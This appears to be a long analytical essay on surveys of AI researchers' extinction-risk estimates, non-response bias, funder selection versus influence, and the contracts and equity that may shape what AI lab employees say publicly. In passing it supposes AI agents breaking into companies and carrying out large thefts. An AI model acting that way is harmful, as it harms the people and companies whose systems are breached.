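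The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organisers asked each participant one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the broadest version, they asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Newspapers reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

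Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that its list of conferences omitted FAccT and AIES, the main ones on AI and ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, complained that for some questions people had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, said the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

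Mitchell's objection matters more for comparisons between fields than for the overall result. Suppose AI Impacts had invited 1,000 AI ethics authors in addition to its 20,000, they had replied at the same rate, and none had put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The share of respondents giving 10% or more would have fallen from about 40% to 38%. But the survey can't show how people in AI ethics rank the risks, and a reader who takes "AI researchers" to include them will be misled.

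Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and its acknowledgements thank Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Berger for help. Katja Grace, who led the survey, writes in *FAQ*, a 2025 post about its methods, that there is little reason to please funders because funding for such work has been easy to find. Much of the money went to participants, to persuade a wider range of people to answer. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Grace slanted the results, but a weaker one to critics of philanthropy, who could say that a donor influences public debate just by paying for a large survey about extinction when nobody pays for an equally large one about discrimination.

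The results don't suggest that the organisers were trying to put extinction first. When they asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves, 86% of respondents said "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes. Manipulation of public opinion came next with 79%, and worsening inequality got 71%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in the published list. This question and the one about extinction went to the same pool of researchers, so the difference comes from the questions. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might deserve concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

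### How much non-response could hide

AI Impacts invited both Dietterich and Mitchell to take its survey, but neither did. Mitchell generally ignores emails from strangers who ask for more work, a habit that has little to do with views on extinction. Dietterich read the questions and declined because of how they treated extinction. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results, suspected that many others had declined for Dietterich's reason, and that researchers who aren't worried about AI had often not opened the survey.

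The size of this effect depends on how much more readily worried people reply. Call people concerned if they put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 40% of the respondents were concerned, though the figure ranges from 38% to 51% with the wording. If *s* is the share of respondents who are concerned, and concerned people reply *r* times as readily as others, the true share is:

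s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are concerned. If 24% of the concerned researchers and 12% of the other 750 reply, the survey gets 60 concerned respondents and 90 others. The response rate is then 15% and 40% of respondents are concerned, as in the real survey, although only 25% of the invited researchers are. The table gives the same calculation for other ratios.

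| How many times as readily concerned people reply | True share concerned | Reply rate of the concerned | Reply rate of others | Share of non-respondents concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% | 14% |

The response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a survey with a 4% rate, like the London one, is no more biased than one with a 15% rate if the ratio is the same. A high response rate helps because it limits how large the bias can be. At 15%, the true share could in theory be anywhere from 6% to 91%, but at 60% it would have to be between 24% and 64%.

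Even a modest difference in response rates could change the headline median. When participants divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 58% of them gave at least 5% to the extremely bad ones, such as extinction. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, they would make up only half of those invited. If the ratio were any higher, the true median would be below 5%.

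A ratio of 3 seems implausible for this survey. A third of the concerned researchers would have had to reply to a vague email about AI progress, compared with one in nine of the others. Grace estimates that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and opinions about extinction seem unlikely to have made a much bigger difference, since the invitation didn't mention extinction. Some differences worked in the opposite direction. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction.

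Grace has a better argument against the idea that enthusiasts dominated the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and they are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause. But this doesn't address the possibility that sceptics are missing, because a researcher who has thought hard about extinction and considers it nonsense may be especially likely to refuse to take part.

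About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In the worst case, all of them were unconcerned, and those who never opened the survey would have behaved the same way. The true share of concerned researchers would then be 34%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to push the median below 5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because many of those who left must have been busy, and extinction didn't come up until the third page.

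For the AI Impacts survey, a ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems most likely, which would put the true share of concerned researchers between about 31% and 40%. The ratio could be higher for the Delphi study, because its volunteers knew they were signing up to assess AI risks. The formula can't correct the Delphi results without an estimate of that ratio, and there is no list of the people who didn't volunteer.

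AI Impacts looked up details such as gender for many non-respondents, but it could not look up their opinions about extinction. The organisers could instead choose a few hundred non-respondents at random and follow up by phone or through colleagues. A one-minute questionnaire could repeat the extinction question and ask who employs and funds them. About 300 answers would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. If 40% of these people were concerned, non-response would not have biased the estimate of concern, while a figure near 22% would mean that concerned researchers had been twice as likely to reply.

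A follow-up survey of people who didn't reply would need answers from most of those chosen, or it would have the same problem as the original survey. Larger payments might not raise the response rate, since AI Impacts once offered $100 and saw no improvement. A cheaper but weaker check would be to compare people who replied at once with those who needed several reminders. If the late repliers were less concerned or more often worked at frontier labs, the people who never replied would probably differ in the same way.

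## How to tell selection from influence, and what the evidence shows

People who work on AI safety take catastrophic risks much more seriously than other researchers do. This gap could mean that funding changes researchers' views, as critics of the donors can argue, or that people who were already worried look for jobs in safety, as defenders can reply. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, however many people answer it.

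Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers rank loss of control over AI as the top risk, and 100 of the 1,000 then join safety organisations. In a case of pure selection, 80 of those 100 might already have held that view, and nobody changes their mind. Then 80% of the researchers inside the organisations rank loss of control first, compared with 13% of those outside (120 of 900), and the overall share is still 20%.

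Now suppose there is only influence, and the 100 join at random. When they start, 20 of them hold the view, and 60 of the other 80 adopt it on the job. The share inside is again 80%. The share outside is 20% (180 of 900), and the overall share has risen to 26%.

Selection and influence produce different results outside the organisations, but the difference can tell them apart only if we know how common the view was at the start. Influence starting with 133 people who held the view would produce the same survey results as selection starting with 200.

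| | Selection | Influence | Influence, lower start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the view at the start | 200 | 200 | 133 |
| Joiners who already held it | 80 | 20 | 13 |
| Joiners who adopted it later | 0 | 60 | 67 |
| Share inside afterwards | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share outside afterwards | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| Overall share afterwards | 20% | 26% | 20% |

Real cases probably involve both selection and influence. If 50 of the joiners already held the view and 30 adopted it after joining, the share inside would again be 80%.

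### Data that could separate them

Researchers could tell selection from influence by asking people for their ranking before and after they change jobs. In the selection case, 80 of the 100 joiners would rank loss of control first before they started, compared with 20 in the influence case.

Both surveys also have to include people who didn't move, because events change everyone's views. Suppose AI agents break into several companies one year, and the share who rank loss of control first rises that year from 50% to 70% among joiners and from 15% to 30% among people who stayed where they were. The job can then account for only 5 points of the joiners' 20-point rise. Economists call this subtraction *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have reacted equally to the news, which is doubtful if the joiners were following it more closely.

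The timing of a change in views can also mislead. A researcher might read a persuasive book in March, apply for a safety job in May and start in September. Surveys in January and December would make it look as if the job had caused a change in views that actually came from the book.

Rejected applicants are a better comparison group than researchers in general, since they also cared enough to apply. But selectors may prefer the most convinced applicants. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety, selects partly on how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety, according to *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026). Its participants and rejected applicants would probably hold different views even if the course changed nobody's mind.

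Comparing applicants just above and just below an admissions cut-off avoids much of this problem. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone above 70. People who scored 71 and people who scored 69 are nearly the same, and a different reviewer might have reversed their places. If those who scored 71 rank loss of control first much more often two years later than those who scored 69, the programme is the most likely reason. This method is called *regression discontinuity*. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) proposes using it on AI safety fellowships. One piece of evidence suggests that luck matters near the cut-off. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers a second time, the changes from the earlier ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale.

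The result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may be easier or harder to persuade than the strongest candidates. Some rejected applicants will also join similar programmes, which would make this programme's effect look smaller than it is.

### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

Even if none of the 1,000 researchers changed their view, the share ranking loss of control first could rise. Over ten years, 180 of the 200 who rank it first might stay in the field on grants, while half of the other 800 leave because they can't find funding. A survey would then find 180 out of 580 ranking loss of control first, or 31%, which is a bigger rise than influence produced in the earlier example. Surveyors would have to trace the people who left to recognise this as a composition effect.

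In Holman and Bruner's simulation, such a shift can build on itself, because researchers train newcomers in proportion to how many trials they run. If 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and five of them use a method that favors a company's drug, those five will train about 25% of the newcomers. If the company pays each of the five to run 100 more trials, they will run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials and train about 44% of the newcomers, who will then qualify for the same funding.

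Independent funding can make this worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that gives grants to anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher who runs 60 alone and 20 more with company money qualifies, while an equally able colleague who runs 60 without company money doesn't. The community reached the truth less often when the agency counted company-funded trials than when it ignored them. If AI is similar, a government that funds the safety researchers with the most publications will partly repeat donors' earlier choices. Expert panels could do the same. The 2026 Delphi study accepted people with two years in a relevant role, which a foundation grant can pay for.

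Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated the next stage, when findings reach policymakers. Scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. A propagandist, modelled on the tobacco industry, picks out genuine results that happen to favour the worse treatment and passes them to policymakers, who also hear directly from some of the scientists. In many runs, the scientists all correctly concluded that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse, even though nobody had faked or hidden a result.

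The trick depends on small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has 10 patients, about 26% of the studies will show, by chance, the treatment working less than half the time. With 100 patients per study, about 13% will, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

Weatherall and his colleagues didn't simulate the funding of favoured researchers, but they argue that it would help the propagandist by producing more convenient results. In their example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's sound research linking asbestos to lung cancer, which gave the industry another cause to point to. An AI funder could likewise pay only for sound work on real dangers and still alter which dangers officials hear about. These models show that the process can work, but data are needed to tell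 whether it has happened in AI.

### Sponsors and results in medicine

The largest body of data on sponsors comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

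The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Companies might have tested better drugs, but drug quality can't explain why the written conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). Either the money influenced how authors wrote up their findings, or companies had picked authors who were already enthusiastic.

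So even this evidence doesn't separate influence from selection. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that such comparisons show that funding bias exists but don't explain how it arises. Researchers have learned more about that from interviews and from internal company documents released in lawsuits.

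The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in 409 trials with some industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry money and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, but trials with only industry money were 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor, not almost three times as likely.

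In nutrition research the gap is far wider. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* examined articles published in ten leading journals in 2018. Findings were favourable to the food industry in 55.6% of articles with industry involvement and 9.7% of a sample without it. The share of unfavourable articles was about the same in both groups, so articles with industry involvement were more often favourable and less often neutral. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly chose questions likely to produce favourable answers, rather than suppressing unfavourable results.

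The choice of research questions is also the closest medical parallel to the dispute about AI risks. Bero and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how industry affects research agendas. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour products and activities they can sell. In another seven, researchers used internal documents to show how companies had reshaped whole fields to support their legal and political positions. Coca-Cola, for instance, was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food.

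It is less clear how much sponsors change the agendas of academics they don't pay. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes some studies that found research skewed towards private needs at universities that work with industry, and others that found no significant skew. It also warns that researchers may overlook outside influences on their own choices, so AI researchers' own accounts of whether a grant changed their priorities would be weak evidence.

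### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A large enough drug trial can show that the sponsored studies were wrong, as happened with the heart drugs, because it measures whether patients live or die. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether extinction should rank above discrimination, so if Coefficient's grantees and Ford's grantees rank the risks differently, that doesn't show which group is mistaken, or whether either is.

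If a disaster never happens, that wouldn't prove experts were wrong to rank it highly, since their warnings might have prevented it. Rankings also depend partly on values, such as how much weight to give to future generations, and no outcome can prove those values wrong.

A funder's preferred result is also harder to identify in AI risk research than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work, so reviewers can label a result favourable without knowing anything about the company's staff. A foundation that has spent a billion dollars on preventing extinction might be pleased to learn that extinction is unlikely, or embarrassed to have spent the money.

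The data on AI experts are also thinner than the data on drug trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials within one area are often similar enough to pool. The papers in the Cochrane review compared more than 8,000 trials. Surveys of AI experts use different questions from one another and rarely include one about who funds the respondents.

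The comparison works better for short-term predictions. For example, researchers with different funders could all forecast how many large thefts AI agents will carry out next year, and a year later anyone could check whether one funder's grantees had guessed too high.

### What AI training programmes have measured

Fellowships and courses are a good place to look for influence because they take in newcomers on a known date. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and the Horizon fellowship. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had admitted people at random. This is a missed opportunity, because the programs reject most applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details.

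There may be more evidence that is unpublished. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of the programme's impact but never shared them publicly.

The programmes mainly track careers, which are better evidence of selection and composition than of influence. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 had shown no interest in doing so. By this count most of them were selected, though a course that helps willing people find jobs also changes who is in the field.

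In a survey of MATS alumni with a 46% response rate, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend may have determined whether some of the others took part, which is how a composition effect would begin. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, estimates that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Without the same figure for rejected applicants, we can't tell how many would have stayed in the field anyway.

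ARENA comes closer to measuring a change of mind. It asks participants at the start and end of each course how confident they are, out of 10, that technical AI safety is the right career for them. Among the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026, the average rose from 7.4 to 8.7. The *ARENA 5.0*, *6.0* and *7.0 Impact Reports* give smaller rises, of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 points.

The high starting scores point to selection. Six of the 26 had accepted full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment before the 2026 course began. The increases in scores may reflect influence, but people can also become surer of a career because they find they are good at it, without changing their view of the danger.

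The most direct before-and-after evidence on beliefs about risk comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction, then took questions from Kestin and the audience for about 50 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

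Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. With so few experts, this result is still compatible with about one expert in four being open to persuasion.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers. They did not check whether the change lasted a month. The study does suggest that an hour of argument can change some people's views, whereas Field's reading experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

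If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, much of the influence may happen before people take their first job. A study that started with the job application would count someone persuaded in a donor-funded campus group as selected, even though donor funding had helped shape their views.

### A study that would settle most of it

None of this evidence tracks how people rank AI risks from before a grant or job until well after it. The closest example Thomas-Walters could find within effective altruism was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh of attendees at the movement's conferences. It used difference-in-differences but did not use the conferences' admissions decisions.

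A better study would ask everyone who applies to a group of fellowships to rank the same list of risks. An outside team would collect the answers and never show them to the selectors, since otherwise applicants would have a reason to write what the funder hopes to read. The team would repeat the survey after one and two years with both accepted and rejected applicants, including those who had left AI.

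Selection would appear at the start as a difference between how applicants and the rest of the field rank risks. Influence would appear later as a gap in rankings between people who scored just above the cut-off for acceptance and those who scored just below it. A composition effect would appear if accepted applicants stayed in the field and rejected applicants left, with neither group changing its rankings.

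The main obstacle is sample size. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of people ranking loss of control first takes nearly 400 people on each side of the cut-off, and a full regression discontinuity would need more. No single programme is that big, but Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a quarter of them were borderline cases, two years of fellows would probably be enough for the simpler comparison, even if only 60% answered the later surveys.

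A lottery for the last few places would give clearer results. Kidd objects that MATS's volunteer mentors choose their own fellows, and that AGI is so close that every cohort matters. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to following up people the programmes have already scored, since that would not change who gets in. Including fellowships with other kinds of funder would show whether any drift towards a funder's priorities is specific to effective altruism.

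Fellows are newcomers, so we would learn little from studying them about people who have spent ten years at a lab. To study those people, the Forecasting Research Institute could add a yearly ranking of risks and a question about employers and funders to its monthly panel, then compare panellists' rankings before and after they change jobs. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 may offer a quicker way to measure the composition effect, because its grantees lost their funder for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. Comparing the share of them who still work in the field with the share of similar researchers whose donors stayed solvent would show how much the money had been keeping people there.

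## Whether equity, contracts and fear of dismissal change what lab employees say

Surveys record what experts say, which may differ from what they believe. If researchers keep their rankings when they join a frontier lab but give different ones in public, surveys taken before and after the move will wrongly suggest that they changed their minds. Anyone measuring whether working at a lab changes researchers' beliefs therefore also has to rule out the possibility that it only changes what they say.

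### What an employee can lose

Lab staff get much of their pay as equity, usually options to buy shares at a fixed price or a promise of shares later. This equity *vests*, meaning that staff earn it over time. People who leave normally keep their vested equity and lose the rest.

Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Staff usually wait for a *tender offer*, in which the company or outside investors buy their shares at a set price. OpenAI has held several, worth $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The 2026 offer was also open to former employees. If a company decides who can sell, it has some power even over people who left years ago.

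Contracts can also restrict speech. A *confidentiality* clause forbids people to share the company's private information, and a *nondisparagement* clause forbids them to criticise the company, even using public facts. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can say that extinction is the top risk but may not be able to describe the test result that convinced them, so outsiders hear an honest ranking that they can't check. A nondisparagement clause can suppress the ranking itself, because calling a risk urgent often implies that the company is handling it badly.

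### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising not to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose vested equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. Such a threat is fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). The secrecy also misled the public, because people who read a former employee's mild remarks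 about OpenAI couldn't know that the person had signed an agreement.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, in a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents. One letter, quoted by mhlakhani (2024), required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which Vox said gave that company sweeping powers. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Kwon told staff that his team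 had noticed the problem about a month earlier, according to Windows Central.

OpenAI then removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Nobody is known to have lost any equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also included nondisparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

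### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Dataconomy (2024).

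All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, whereas the one current DeepMind employee gave his name. These are too few people to infer much about which company's staff were more afraid, but some OpenAI employees did have concerns about risk that they would not express under their own names. Their letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction.

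Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group made few specific allegations. The only one Kokotajlo made in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Either confidentiality clauses or having nothing worse to report would explain the lack of detail.

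The next dispute was about what staff could tell the government. On 1 July, representatives of one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint against OpenAI, Associated Press (2024) reported. They alleged that its agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* summarises a further allegation that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman a month later (Grassley (2024)).

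### What the shares are worth now

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies that price by the 2.8 billion shares underlying staff options and stock awards. The total averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

The average overstates what a typical employee has. It ignores tax and what option holders must pay for their shares, it includes equity that hasn't vested, and people who joined early presumably hold far more than recent recruits. Even so, a warning that lowered the share price by 1% would cost someone with the average holding about $440,000 on paper. Few employees could move the price that much, though a widely read resignation letter might.

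Most of this equity is still under a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the next release dates as 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with a much larger release after the annual results. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so staff holdings lost about a fifth of their value in two days.

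A lock-up doesn't restrict what people may say, but it gives them a reason to be tactful until they can sell their shares. In the longer run, a listing should make former employees freer to talk, because they can sell vested shares on the stock market without waiting for the company to arrange a tender offer.

OpenAI's staff don't have that option yet. The company has delayed its listing until the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

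### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers publicly left AI labs in the same week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. Sharma also wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, but gave few details about the company. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, Hitzig warned that users had confided in the chatbot about their health and relationships, and that ads based on what they had shared could manipulate them.

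Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He gave up that equity by leaving early, which is some evidence that he meant his warning. He still owns OpenAI equity, but his warning is unlikely to raise its value. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to.

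David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, Robinson called the company's culture "broken". He argued that its practice of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). Robinson's essay differs sharply in tone from his official reports, but it isn't clear when he reached his conclusion, so he may have changed his mind late rather than held back for years.

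These four people had different top concerns. Coxon feared extinction, Hitzig objected to a commercial product, Robinson criticised the way OpenAI manages risk, and Sharma worried about several crises at once. If equity and contracts discourage lab staff from speaking out, they seem to do so on present-day harms as well as existential risk.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October it said they had broken company rules on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). A week later the researchers disputed this in a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

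*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations and a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

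Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. Even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss them, the dismissals may have frightened their colleagues. The three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but fear would be a natural reaction if staff no longer knew what they could safely tell an outside evaluator. But the dispute was about sharing information, and neither side has said that OpenAI punished anyone for ranking one risk above another.

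### Staff who speak out and stay

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best evidence that lab employees can speak freely. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote on X that Coxon was right, put the chance of extinction at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that nobody had leaked these remarks and that Hubinger wasn't leaving. A company that punished all criticism would be unlikely to have let the remarks stand two months before its shares went on sale.

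However, Anthropic's founders have warned of catastrophe for years, so a high estimate of extinction risk is close to the company's position. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is stronger evidence that employees can speak freely, though he softened it by adding that Anthropic was trying its best. A harder test would be whether a current employee could say that the company should stop training new models, or that its market power worries them more than rogue AI.

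Social pressure at such a company could also cause public statements to exaggerate how highly its staff rank extinction. An engineer at Anthropic who privately thinks the talk of extinction is overblown, for example, may prefer not to say so among colleagues who joined to prevent it.

### Why public statements can't reveal silence

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and 20 of them publicly name extinction as the top risk. We can't tell from those statements alone whether only those 20 hold this view or whether 2,000 employees do and the other 1,980 are keeping quiet.

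Public warnings can also misrepresent how employees rank risks if those worried about one risk are more likely to speak out than those worried about another. Suppose 500 employees rank extinction first and 500 rank job losses first, but 4% of the first group speak out and 1% of the second. A journalist would count 20 warnings about extinction and five about job losses, and would wrongly conclude that staff were four times as likely to rank extinction first.

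People who leave are a poor guide to those who stay, because they are often unusually alarmed, unusually able to afford leaving, or both. Those who stay may be less worried, or they may think they can do more good inside. When Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit in October 2026, he accepted the second reason, granting that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public (Bengio 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He has an interest in their leaving, since he wants some of them to join his nonprofit, LawZero. He also quotes Coxon's explanation that colleagues stayed because they had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. People who feel that way might say nothing even if they had no equity and nobody could fire them.

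If many people followed Bengio's advice, a smaller share of the remaining lab staff would rank extinction first, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Bengio, who was at a university, says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He seems to have said what he believed at the time rather than withheld concerns, so an anonymous survey would not have revealed his later view.

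### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the main American protection written for AI developers' staff. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

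SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and probably many engineers who train models. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. The report must also concern either a danger that meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe or a violation of SB 53 itself, so an employee who thinks discrimination is the company's worst problem gets little protection. An older Californian law protects staff who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained.

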